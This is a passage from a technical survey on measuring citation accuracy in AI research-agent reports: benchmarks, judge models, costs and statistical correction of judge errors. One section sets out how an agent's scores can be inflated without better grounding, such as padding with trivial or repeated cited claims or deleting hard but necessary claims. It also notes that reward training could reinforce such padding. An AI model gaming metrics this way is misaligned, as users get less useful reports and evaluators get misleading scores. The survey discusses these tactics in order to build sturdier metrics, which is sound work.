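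That study gives Perplexity's agent a precision of 5.25% but 29 supported citations per report, a combination that is hard to believe. If its reports were all similar, each would need about 560 cited statements to produce both figures. Averaging per report can make precision low even when the average number of supported citations is high, but for a gap this large, a few reports would have to contain nearly all the supported citations. A fault in the extraction or scoring is more likely.

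All these results are now out of date, because they come from older agents and judges. In May 2026, Du and colleagues replaced FACT's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini, and since June the leaderboard has accepted only results from the new evaluators. Newer agents don't necessarily score higher. Shi and colleagues' August 2026 agent, DualGraph, had a precision below 60%, though with a different judge.

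The evidence that FACT agrees with people is also more limited than the abstract of the ICLR version suggests. It refers to extensive experiments with people and describes both of the benchmark's methods as highly aligned with expert judges, but the main experiment, with more than 70 annotators, tested the rubric grades. Du and colleagues tested FACT's verdicts in the much smaller comparison on 100 statement-link pairs. That comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it doesn't show how well its replacement, GPT-5.4-mini, agrees with people. To choose the new rubric judge, GPT-5.5, they compared three candidates with human grades on 200 reports, but they gave no such figures for GPT-5.4-mini.

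### Counting errors in LiveResearchBench

LiveResearchBench has 100 tasks, many of which require current information. Wang and colleagues measure citations in two ways, neither of which is a simple share of claims.

Wang and colleagues measure coverage with a score called citation association. Two judge models look for factual claims with missing or misplaced citations, and the report loses points from a starting score of 100 for each one they find. OpenAI's o3 agent scored 30.9, and Deerflow+, a multi-agent system that Wang and colleagues adapted, scored 81.4. Because points are deducted for each faulty claim, whatever share of the claims it represents, a long report has more chances to lose points than a short one with the same coverage. OpenAI's agent wrote some of the longest reports in the test, so its low score may partly reflect their length, but Wang and colleagues also observed that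 it often left key statements uncited.

For citation accuracy, a judge with web access counts three kinds of error: links that don't work, links to irrelevant pages, and sources that don't support the claim. Wang and colleagues applied this check to three leading systems on two kinds of task:

| System | Errors per report, broad information search | Errors per report, market analysis |
|---|---|---|
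| GPT-5 with search | 19.2 | 65.0 |
| Grok-4 Deep Research | 47.0 | 74.2 |
| Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | 29.9 | 91.9 |

In most of the errors, the cited source didn't support the claim. Open Deep Research made the most errors in market analysis, even though it had the second-highest score for citation association, at 77.2. So an agent can cite most of its claims and still have many bad citations. But we can't calculate precision from these error counts without the total number of citations. For example, 92 bad citations would mean a precision of 8% if the report had 100 citations, but over 90% if it had 1,000.

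Scores also depend on how errors are counted. LiveResearchBench counts a dead link as one error, even if the report cites it for ten claims. But if a claim has five citations and only one supports it, the other four each count as an error. If a claim needs two sources read together, both can count as errors. These rules discourage extra citations, while FACT rewards them as long as each source supports the claim.

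### How scores rise without better grounding

An agent's developer can raise any of these scores without making the reports more useful or better grounded. Here is what happens to the ten-claim report after six simple changes:

| Change | Precision | Coverage | Recall | Supported citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% | 60% | 6 |
| Remove the two bad citations but keep the claims | 100% | 60% | 60% | 6 |
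| Add an irrelevant citation to each uncited claim | 60% | 100% | 60% | 6 |
| Add four more good citations to one supported claim | 83% | 80% | 60% | 10 |
| Repeat three supported claims in a summary, with their citations | 82% | 85% | 69% | 9 |
| Add ten trivial claims, each with a good citation | 89% | 90% | 80% | 16 |
| Delete the four unsupported claims | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6 |

Recall is hard to inflate just by adding or removing citations, because its denominator includes every claim. But a report can still raise its recall by adding repeated or trivial claims with citations that support them. For example, a report on a new drug can score higher by adding a cited statement that the manufacturer's head office is in Basel.

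Deleting unsupported claims helps the reader if the claims were guesses. But if the user had asked whether the drug is safe in pregnancy, and the agent deleted its answer because the evidence was hard to find, the report would be less useful and still get a perfect score.

Lenient verdicts can also inflate scores. An agent may cite a long document full of figures, and a judge may approve a claim because its number appears somewhere in the document. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studied numbers in papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. The typical error was to report a real result for the wrong thing. A check that only looked for each number in the agent's recorded outputs accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims and 88% of deliberately wrong decoy values. These numbers came from experiments, not web pages, but a citation judge that looks for a matching number would have the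 same weakness.

Inflation is a bigger worry when developers use citation scores to train agents, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. There is little published evidence on whether this has happened. *Thomson* describes a training reward that checks individual claims against sources and also gives credit to claims that follow from ones that have passed. This is fair to conclusions that combine several findings, but it could also reward padding, because a paraphrase or weaker version of a supported claim always follows from it. For example, a report that has established that a drug halved relapses in a trial could add that the drug reduced relapses in that trial, and that relapses were less common with the drug, and earn credit for both. Removing claims that add nothing to earlier ones would prevent this.

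### Scores that are harder to inflate

Removing duplicates is the easiest remedy. FACT's rule handles a summary that repeats facts and links, but an agent can avoid it by citing another page for the same fact. A stricter rule would merge all statements of the same fact, whatever they cite, and count the fact once. The checker should still record every citation, since a reader may follow any of them.

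To deal with trivial claims, a checker can weight claims by importance. If claim *i* has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 if it isn't, the score is

Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Chen and colleagues use this formula for rubric criteria, with half credit for partial coverage, and it would work equally well for claims. Suppose two of the unsupported claims in the example are the report's main conclusions and have a weight of 5 each, while the other eight claims have a weight of 1 each. The supported claims then make up 6 of the total weight of 18, so the score is 33% instead of 60%. Adding ten trivial supported claims with a weight of 0.1 each raises the score only to 37%. Without weights, adding them would raise it from 60% to 80%.

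The weights are hard to decide. Experts can weight the criteria for a question in advance, as they did for ResearcherBench, but nobody knows which claims a report will contain until it is written. A judge model would have to weight the claims, and its mistakes would add another source of error. It should probably be given the user's question, because the location of a manufacturer's head office is trivial in a report on side effects but not in one on corporate tax.

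Neither remedy penalizes a report for leaving out something important. To do that, a benchmark has to list the facts a good answer should contain and measure what share of them the report includes. *DeepResearchGym* checks reports against key points in this way. A report that contains 5 of 12 needed facts scores 42%, and adding trivia doesn't raise its score.

DeepResearch Bench II, by Li, Du and colleagues (2026), replaces FACT with a measure of this kind, called information recall. The benchmark has 132 tasks and 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task, for information recall, analysis and presentation. Language models and people derived the criteria from investigative articles by experts, with over 400 hours of expert review. When the benchmark was released in February 2026, the strongest systems met fewer than half of the criteria. DuMate, a research agent by Yan, Xu and colleagues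 (2026), had reached 61.95% by June.

According to Shi and colleagues, information recall more directly measures whether an agent has found the relevant evidence. But a report could state every necessary fact and still attach the wrong link to each one.

This risk is real, as the revision study shows. Chen and colleagues gave agents the instruction "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." For Perplexity's Sonar agent, on one of the three sets of questions, the scores changed like this:

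| Score | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the rubric's content criteria | 70.9% | 65.7% |
| Presentation | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Supported share of cited claims | 71.7% | 16.1% |
| Supported share of all claims | 56.4% | 8.3% |

On a rubric, the report would have scored higher for presentation and slightly lower for content, even though most of its citations no longer supported their claims. The pattern was the same on the other two sets of questions. Sonar was an extreme case. For the other agents with citation scores, the supported share of cited claims fell by 2 to 10 points. *ClaimProbe* (2026) likewise found omissions and misattributions that stable rubric scores had hidden.

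A benchmark can combine both tests by counting a necessary fact only if the report states it and cites a source that supports it. If the sources supported three of the five necessary facts in the earlier example, the score would be 3 out of 12, or 25%. A report couldn't raise this score by citing trivial claims or by deleting a difficult but necessary one. However, the score covers only the facts on the list, so the benchmark should also publish the five basic counts for each report. Readers could then calculate the common scores they need and see when a high percentage is based on very few claims.

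## Cost and context length

The price of a citation check depends mostly on how much source text the judge model reads. A single check is cheap, but a report needs many, and each may require the model to read a long web page or paper.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words. Companies charge by the token, usually more for output (what the model writes) than for input (what it reads). Han and colleagues list GPT-5-mini, the judge in DEER, at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, including the instructions, the source text, the claims and the answer.

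### Counting the tokens

Take a report with 120 cited claims and 40 cited pages, so three claims per page, and suppose each page has 12,000 tokens.

| Method | Calculation | Input tokens | Input price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim separately, with the full page | 120 × 12,000 | 1,440,000 | $0.36 |
| All claims about a page together, with the full page | 40 × 12,000 | 480,000 | $0.12 |
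| Each claim separately, with 1,500 tokens of passages | 120 × 1,500 | 180,000 | $0.05 |

The first method is wasteful because the judge reads every page three times. If all 40 pages went into one call, the judge would still read 480,000 tokens, the same as in the second method. The call would also need a very large context window, and the judge might find support for a claim on a page the claim doesn't cite.

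Perplexity's Sonar agent writes reports of about this size. Its first drafts averaged 126 cited claims and 32 citations in the revision study by Chen and colleagues. Drafts from OpenAI's agent averaged 29 cited claims and 15 citations, so they would be much cheaper to check.

These costs are small compared with the $5 to $8 that Chen and colleagues estimate it costs to write a report with o3-deep-research, OpenAI's larger research model. They matter more when a benchmark checks thousands of reports or when the judge is expensive. Han and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens, so the first method would cost $21.60 per report and the third $2.70.

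The table leaves out claim extraction, which can use many tokens on long reports. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 200 Chinese reports from four research agents. The median report has about 9,600 tokens and the longest about 158,000. DEER's extraction step rereads the whole report for every 20 sentences. Assuming 32 tokens per sentence, the median report would need 15 calls and 144,000 input tokens, while the longest would need about 247 calls and 39 million input tokens. The longest report is 16 times as long as the median one but would take about 270 times as many input tokens, because both the number of calls and the length of each call grow with the report.

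### Testing the savings

Han and colleagues tested grouping and passage retrieval with GPT-5-mini. To group claims, they gave the judge up to 10 or 20 claims about the same page in one call. For retrieval, they cut each source into chunks of about 1,000 tokens and gave the judge only the two chunks most similar to the claim. Their prices are per thousand claims, so checking the 120 claims in the example report costs 12% of each price.

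| Claims per call | Text the judge reads | F1 | Price per 1,000 claims | Price for 120 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full page | 87.3% | $12.84 | $1.54 |
| Up to 10 | Full page | 90.9% | $3.65 | $0.44 |
| Up to 20 | Full page | 91.6% | $3.46 | $0.42 |
| Up to 10 | Retrieved passages | 83.1% | $0.95 | $0.11 |
| Up to 20 | Retrieved passages | 87.3% | $0.95 | $0.11 |

Judging claims one at a time costs $1.54 here, compared with $0.36 for input alone in the earlier calculation. Output accounts for some of the difference. DEER's test probably also used sources much longer than 12,000 tokens, or several sources per claim, because $12.84 per thousand claims would pay for about 51,000 input tokens per claim. The full-page prices are therefore too high for the example report, but the $0.11 for retrieved passages should be about right, since it hardly depends on page length.

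Raising the limit from 10 to 20 claims saved little, probably because few pages had more than 10 claims to check. The example report has three claims per page, so grouping can cut its input by a factor of three at most.

The accuracy figures are much less certain than the prices because they come from the 87 readable claims in DEER's human check. Only 5 of those claims were unsupported, so a judge that approved everything would have an F1 of 97%, better than any method in the table. The published scores imply that the judge recognised 65 of the 82 supported claims when it judged them one at a time, 71 in groups of up to 20 with full pages, and 65 in groups of up to 20 with retrieved passages. It wrongly approved two of the five unsupported claims in all three cases. The difference between F1 scores of 87.3% and 91.6% is therefore six claims.

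### Why grouping didn't lower accuracy

With full pages, a judge reads the same source text whether it judges one claim or several. Having to keep 20 claims apart could still make it do worse, but the other claims may also help, because they come from the same report and can show what a vague claim refers to. If one claim names a trial and the next mentions only "the treatment group", a judge that sees both can tell which group the report means.

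A less reassuring explanation is that grouping makes the judge more lenient. If a page supports the first four claims in a group, the judge may check the fifth less carefully. Leniency raises F1 on a test set where nearly every claim is supported, and the set's five unsupported claims are too few to detect it.

Han and colleagues also made a harder test set by reversing the meaning of supported claims or changing their numbers. With four retrieved passages per claim, the judge was right on 89.0% of these claims in groups of 10 and 89.6% in groups of 20. Doubling the group size did no visible harm, but these results don't show how groups compare with single claims. A checker that groups claims should rejudge a sample of them one at a time to see whether the verdicts change.

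### What passage retrieval misses

Retrieval works well when the evidence uses the same words as the claim and is in one place. If a report gives an unemployment rate of 14.2% and the source gives 12.4%, a search for the claim will probably find the right sentence, and the judge can detect the mismatch. DEER's altered claims are mostly of this kind, which may be why accuracy on them was high.

Retrieval is more likely to fail when a passage and its conditions are far apart. Suppose a paper's abstract says that a drug halved relapses, and a results section 15 pages later limits this to patients under 40. A search for "the drug halved relapses" may return the abstract and the introduction, and the judge will approve a claim that the full paper doesn't support. The opposite error occurs when the evidence is spread out. If a claim compares spending in three regions and the source covers each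 in its own chapter, two chunks can't contain all the evidence, so the judge will reject a claim that the source supports. Checking a claim about what a source leaves out, such as "the audit does not mention pensions", requires the whole text.

In Han and colleagues' test, giving the judge four passages instead of two raised accuracy on the 87 human-labelled claims from 77.0% to 79.3%, a difference of two claims, and raised the price by 35%. Letting the judge reason for longer with two passages more than tripled the price, to $3.34 per thousand claims, and left accuracy at 77.0%. The judge could have read the full pages in groups at that price.

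In the example report, checking passages first and opening the full page only for claims that fail saves few tokens. DEER's judge rejected 20 of the 87 claims, or 23%, when it read two passages per claim. If failures were spread randomly over the 40 pages, about 22 pages would have at least one failed claim. Reading those in full takes 264,000 tokens on top of the 180,000 for the passage check, or about 440,000 in total. Reading every page once takes 480,000 and would also catch claims that the passage check wrongly approved.

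There is little direct evidence on how the length of a source affects a judge's accuracy. Han and colleagues warn that irrelevant text in long documents can lead a model to hallucinate, but their judge did better with full pages than with retrieved passages. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because retrieval removes relevant evidence as well as irrelevant text. A better test would put the same evidence into documents of different lengths and compare the verdicts.

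### Other ways to save

**Cheaper judges.** *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judge models on 624 claim-source pairs. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B. Their F1 scores for judging whether the source supported the claim were 75.0% and 64.9%, and the margins of error for all eight models overlapped. However, only about 115 of the pairs were supported, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the supported claims, while GPT-5.4-mini, another inexpensive model, rejected 18%. So there is no need to buy the most expensive judge, but the cheapest may be a poor choice.

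**Prompt caching.** Some providers charge less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, judging the 120 claims one at a time with full pages would cost as much as 576,000 ordinary tokens instead of 1.44 million. That is close to the price of grouping, and the claims can't influence each other. To get the discount on a repeated page, the prompt has to put the page before the claim. Han and colleagues and Leung and colleagues both put the claim first, so the page would be charged at full price each time.

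Chen and colleagues have a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, summarise each cited page, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the summary. A general summary is likely to leave out the kind of detail that reports cite, such as one figure from a table, and the judge then rejects a good citation. If the summary drops a condition, the judge may approve a bad citation. Chen and colleagues checked 60 of their judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 95.8%, but those verdicts were about whether reports covered the required content, so the check doesn't show how accurate the citation verdicts are.

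*Who is the Agent to Blame?* tested open-source research agents and found that 0.9% of the sampled sentences in one system's single-page summaries were faulty, compared with 14.9% in another's. The systems used different small models, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b. These figures don't include omissions, which are probably a bigger danger for a citation check than errors in what the summaries contain.

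**Truncation** means reading only the beginning of a page. The same two systems cut pages off at 50,000 and 200,000 characters (about 12,500 and 50,000 tokens) before summarising them. A 40-page paper with 500 words per page has around 107,000 characters, so the lower limit would remove more than half of it, probably including most of the results. A checker that truncates sources should record which ones it cut, so that it doesn't report a claim as "not mentioned" when it has read only part of the source.

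Checking a random sample of the claims also saves money but adds some sampling error, and it saves less when claims are grouped by page. In the example report, a random quarter of the claims, 30 out of 120, would come from about 23 of the 40 pages, so the judge would read 58% of the source text to check 25% of the claims. If the judge reads only retrieved passages, the cost falls in proportion to the sample size.

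All these methods are cheap because the report already names the source. DeepFact-Eval, built by Huang and colleagues, instead tests claims against the wider literature and costs $1.16 per claim, or $0.21 per claim when it checks them in groups of ten.

### Extracting and judging in one step

VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, needs many model calls even for a short text. An answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims takes 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 web searches and 23 calls to judge the results. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract and judge the claims in a single call. It searches the web for each sentence, then gives the model the combined results and the whole answer. The model returns a list of claims, each labelled supported or unsupported.

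Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. However, their average times, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, make it only 4.5 times as fast. The higher figure may be an average of the speedups for individual answers.

VeriScore's and VeriFastScore's scores had a correlation of 0.80 across answers and 0.94 across the 12 language models that wrote them. The two methods agreed much less on individual claims. VeriFastScore found 66% of VeriScore's claims and gave them the same label, gave another 17.6% a different label, and missed 15%. Some of these differences may be improvements, since VeriScore also makes mistakes. But a citation check requires reliable verdicts on individual claims as well as good averages.

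The method would also have to handle far more text. The answers in its tests averaged 300 to 370 tokens, with about 4,000 tokens of evidence. The median research report is about 26 times as long as those answers, and the 40 pages in the example contain 120 times as much evidence. Even at the shorter length, GPT-4o missed 71% of the claims when given three worked examples but no special training.

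A more basic problem is that VeriFastScore pools all the evidence, so a claim can pass because of a page that the report cites for a different claim. To check citations, a single-step model would have to take one source at a time, along with the sentences that cite it. This would be the same as grouping claims by page, except that the model would also extract the claims in the same call.

### Checking each agent against its own inputs

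Many research agents are teams of agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* tests three systems in which searchers shorten the web pages, researchers write notes with citations, and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. One also has a separate reporter that writes the first draft. A checker can compare what each agent wrote with the material that agent received, instead of comparing the report with hundreds of full pages. For example, it can compare the orchestrator's sentences with the researchers' notes, which are much shorter than the original pages.

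The test for one sentence works like this:

1. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. A program confirms that the passages really appear there. If they don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
2. The judge finds the citations attached to each passage and sets aside the passages without any. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
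3. The judge looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the agent dropped them.
4. The judge keeps only passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these passages aren't enough to support it, the sentence has insufficient citations. Otherwise, it passes.

In one example, a researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, or roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The press release gives the amount but not the percentage, which came from other documents that the researcher had read but didn't cite. The sentence therefore has insufficient citations.

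To find where an error in the final report began, the checker first compares the orchestrator's sentence with its input. If they match, the checker follows the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeats the comparison until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

This shortens the text the judge reads, but it doesn't necessarily lower the price. A sentence that passes needs at least six calls to the judge, and more if the checker has to trace it back through several agents. The main benefit is that developers learn which part of their system to fix.

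### How far to trust the diagnosis

Human annotators applied the same test to 50 sentences from AI-Q, a research system by Nvidia. Two people labelled each sentence, and a third decided when they disagreed. The automatic method chose the same label as the humans for 76% of the sentences. This is reasonable for a task with six possible labels, but with only 50 sentences the true rate could be from about 63% to 86%. The sample included no sentences from the other two systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

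The researchers then ran each system on 20 questions from *DeepResearch Bench*. The share of errors in the final reports that arose at the orchestrator was 84.7% in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, about 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

The result for AI-Q is surprising because its researcher agents made far more mistakes than its orchestrator. The checker found errors in 70.8% of the sentences sampled from the researchers and 30.9% of those sampled from the orchestrator. Many of the researchers' errors may never have reached the final report, because the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes.

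The method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator. The search starts there and stops at the first error, so a false alarm at the orchestrator ends the search before the checker examines any other agent. The method also attributes the error to the orchestrator when a researcher leaves out a citation and the orchestrator uses the uncited note. The 84.7% is therefore probably too high, although we can't tell by how much from the method's overall error rate.

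A follow-up experiment suggests that the diagnosis is still useful. When AI-Q's orchestrator was told not to use information without citations, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 questions. Replacing the researchers' notes with excerpts from the original pages raised it to 69.7%. The standard errors were between 3 and 4 points, so either gain could partly be chance. After the new instruction, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell to 77.0%.

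The method also needs records of what every agent read and wrote, and the researchers had to write separate software for each system to extract them from its logs. Outsiders usually can't get these records for commercial agents, so for those agents the method is mainly useful to the companies that run them. Where the records exist, an ordinary citation check can use them too, because they contain the pages as the agent saw them.

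## How errors add up in the final score

The judge model approves some claims that their sources don't support and rejects some that they do. Wrong approvals raise the score and wrong rejections lower it, so the size and direction of the total error depend on how many supported and unsupported claims a report contains.

### The formula and its correction

Two rates describe the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly supported claims that it approves, and specificity is the share of truly unsupported claims that it rejects. If p is the true share of supported claims, the score will on average be

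observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

A lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 accepts 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. If 80% of an agent's claims are supported, its observed score is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 82%. An agent with 90% of its claims supported scores 88.5%. The first score is 2 points too high and the second is 1.5 points too low, so the 10-point gap between the agents shrinks to 6.5 points.

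The judge's errors always multiply the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. Here J is 0.65. A judge that approves everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, so every agent scores 100%.

Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first agent, (0.82 − 0.30) / 0.65 recovers the true 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

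The correction depends on accurate values for the two rates. If the checker assumed the judge's specificity was 0.70 but it was really 0.60, the correction would turn an observed 82% into 80%, while the true share would be about 76%.

### False alarms among the flagged claims

A user who wants to fix a report cares less about the score than about the flagged claims, meaning those that the judge rejects. When most claims are sound, many of the flags are false alarms, even if the judge seldom rejects a good claim. The same judge would produce these results on 1,000 claims:

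| True supported share | Observed score | Flagged claims | Flagged but actually supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% | 310 | 30 (10%) |
| 80% | 82.0% | 180 | 40 (22%) |
| 90% | 88.5% | 115 | 45 (39%) |
| 98% | 93.7% | 63 | 49 (78%) |

When 90% of 1,000 claims are supported, the judge wrongly flags 45 of the 900 supported claims (5%) and correctly flags 70 of the 100 unsupported ones (70%). As agents get better at citing, false alarms will make up a larger share of the flags unless judges improve too.

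Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured this problem by hand. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages retrieved from four European guidelines. The researchers ran the check three times with each of four retrieval set-ups, and audited all 606 cases in which the verifier first labelled a claim as refuted:

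| Result of the audit | Cases |
|---|---|
| The claim really contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim was consistent with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| Another source backed the claim, and the guideline didn't contradict it | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the refutations identified true hallucinations, and 39% were plain verifier errors. A citation check might count the remaining 87 cases as justified flags, because the guideline at hand didn't support those claims, but about two in five flags would still be wrong.

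The 606 cases came from only 160 distinct claims because repeated runs often flagged the same claim. Of those claims, 75 were verifier errors and 59 were true hallucinations.

This happened even though the verifier rarely rejected a correct claim. It accepted 14,274 claims, and a medical expert who reviewed 100 of them without seeing the verdicts found 5 that were wrong. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong. These figures suggest that the verifier refuted fewer than 2% of the correct claims and probably missed more errors than it caught. The estimate of missed errors is very uncertain, ranging from about 100 to nearly 1,000, and depends on one expert's judgment.

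False alarms can also damage a report if an agent acts on them automatically. In this system, GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims. Of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted, 15 were correct before the rewrite and wrong after it. Masimov and colleagues found that the verifier's flags were more reliable when they recurred across retrieval set-ups. A claim flagged under all four set-ups was a true hallucination 56% of the time, compared with 26% for a claim flagged under only one.

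### Claims that never reach the judge

Extraction errors can distort the score before the judge checks any claims. Suppose a report has 80 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones, and the extraction step misses 4 of the supported claims and 6 of the unsupported ones. The judge then receives 76 supported claims and 14 unsupported ones, so even a perfect judge would score the report at 76/90, or 84.4%, instead of 80%.

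Missing claims at random leaves the score about the same. Suppose 80 of a report's 100 claims are supported and the extractor misses 10. If 8 of the missed claims were supported and 2 unsupported, the score would still be 72/90, or 80%. But the misses may well not be random, because vague sentences are harder both to extract and to support. If all 10 missed claims were unsupported, the score would rise to 88.9%, and if all were supported, it would fall to 77.8%. An extraction recall of 90%, about what DEER's models achieved, can therefore produce scores 11 points apart.

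The Rogan-Gladen correction can't remove the error from claims that the extraction step missed. With the lenient judge, the 90 extracted claims would score 84.9%, and the correction would bring that back to 84.4%, the supported share of the extracted claims. To estimate the remaining error, someone has to read a few whole reports, list the missed claims, and check those against their sources too.

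### Why raw agreement misleads

Many papers validate a judge by how often it agrees with people. That figure depends on the share of test claims that are supported, as well as on the judge. If 90% of the claims are supported, the lenient judge would agree with perfect human labels 92.5% of the time, while a program that approved every claim would agree 90% of the time.

Naboulsi (2026) encountered this problem in a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* The study measures how often language models invent references, so its judge mainly checks whether a cited work exists, not whether it supports a claim. Database lookups come first, and a language model with web search then examines the citations they didn't confirm.

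The registered plan required at least 90% agreement with hand-checked labels, and the system reached 96% on 50 citations. But 44 of those citations were real, so answering "real" every time would have scored 88%. The system labeled only four more citations correctly than that, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.125). The p-value implies that the system approved all 44 real citations and caught four of the six fake ones. Its sensitivity looks perfect, but six fake citations are far too few to measure its specificity.

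Naboulsi therefore labelled another 150 citations, chosen to include more fakes. Accuracy, weighted to reflect the full collection, was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for always answering "real", and this time the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The 71.9% is much better evidence that the system works than the earlier 96%. The drop doesn't show that the system got worse, because the two figures come from different collections and labelling procedures.

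The larger sample also showed that the system was often wrong when it relied on the databases alone. When the language model overruled the databases and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. But only 12 of 20 citations were right when the databases had confirmed them and the model never examined them. Naboulsi arranged for the 6,852 citations at risk of this error to be judged again, which raised one of the study's main effects, the extra fabrication caused by asking for citations instead of just a long answer, from 12.6 to 28.4 percentage points. Naboulsi did all the human labeling alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with the labels.

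A validation set for a citation judge should likewise contain plenty of unsupported claims, and the results should give sensitivity and specificity separately. DEER's human check had only 5 unsupported claims out of 87, too few to measure specificity.

### When errors cancel out

Wrong verdicts might matter little for a total if wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) offer evidence in *LLMpedia* that they do. They had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to label claims as supported, refuted or insufficient (the evidence doesn't settle the claim). For articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, GPT-4.1-nano labelled 68.4% of claims as supported, 30.5% as insufficient and 1.2% as refuted.

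To test the judge, Saeed and Razniewski drew 33 claims with each label and had a person check them. The person agreed with 87.9% of the verdicts, labeling 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. Since the supported total rose only from 33 to 37, they conclude that the errors largely cancel and that the 68.4% figure is robust.

The errors offset each other only in a sample with equal numbers of each label. A third of the sampled claims were labeled "refuted", and the person changed several of those to "supported". In the encyclopedia, refuted claims are too rare to offset much. The person rejected 4 of the 33 "supported" verdicts, or 12%. If that rate holds for the 68.4% of the encyclopedia's claims with this label, the score drops by about 8 points. The person changed only 2 of the 33 "insufficient" verdicts, which can add back at most 2 points, and the refuted claims can add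 back at most 1.2. The human figure for the encyclopedia would then be between 60% and 63%, which would make the judge's score 5 to 8 points too high.

That estimate is rough because it depends on four disagreements. The published figures for refuted claims are also inconsistent. The person reportedly agreed with 81.8% of the 33 "refuted" verdicts, or 27 of them, but labelled only 24 claims as refuted in total.

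Errors do cancel when the wrong approvals and the wrong rejections are equal in number:

(1 − specificity) × (1 − p) = (1 − sensitivity) × p

For the lenient judge, this happens only when the true share is 85.7%. A benchmark might show near-perfect agreement on totals just because its reports are close to that point, and the same judge would then give wrong totals for better or worse reports. Measured differences between agents would still shrink by the factor J.

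### Using a small human-labelled sample

To correct a score, a checker needs some claims with reliable human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in those labels distort the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity. Even with perfect labels, a small sample gives only rough estimates of the two rates, so the final score is uncertain too.

A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For the Rogan-Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues use this approximate variance:

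variance = [observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of claims the judge checked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the human-labelled sample. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also make slight adjustments that improve the interval when samples are small.

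Suppose the lenient judge checks 1,000 claims, of which 80% are truly supported, and people label 200 claims, 160 as supported and 40 as unsupported. If the claims are independent, the formula gives a margin of 7.1 points. Most of that comes from the labelled sample, since the margin would still be 6 points with an unlimited number of judged claims.

The 2.4-point margin on the raw score of 82% ignores the judge's errors. For an agent with a true share of 60%, the raw score would be 69% with a margin of 2.9 points, so the interval would miss the true value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a similar judge, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of p. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

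In this example, using only the 200 human labels and ignoring the judge would be better than the Rogan-Gladen correction, with a margin of 5.5 points instead of 7.1. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the corrected judge did better than human labels alone.

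A newer method, prediction-powered inference, combines the two. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. In the version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes, the estimate is

human share in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's share on all claims − judge's share in the labelled sample)

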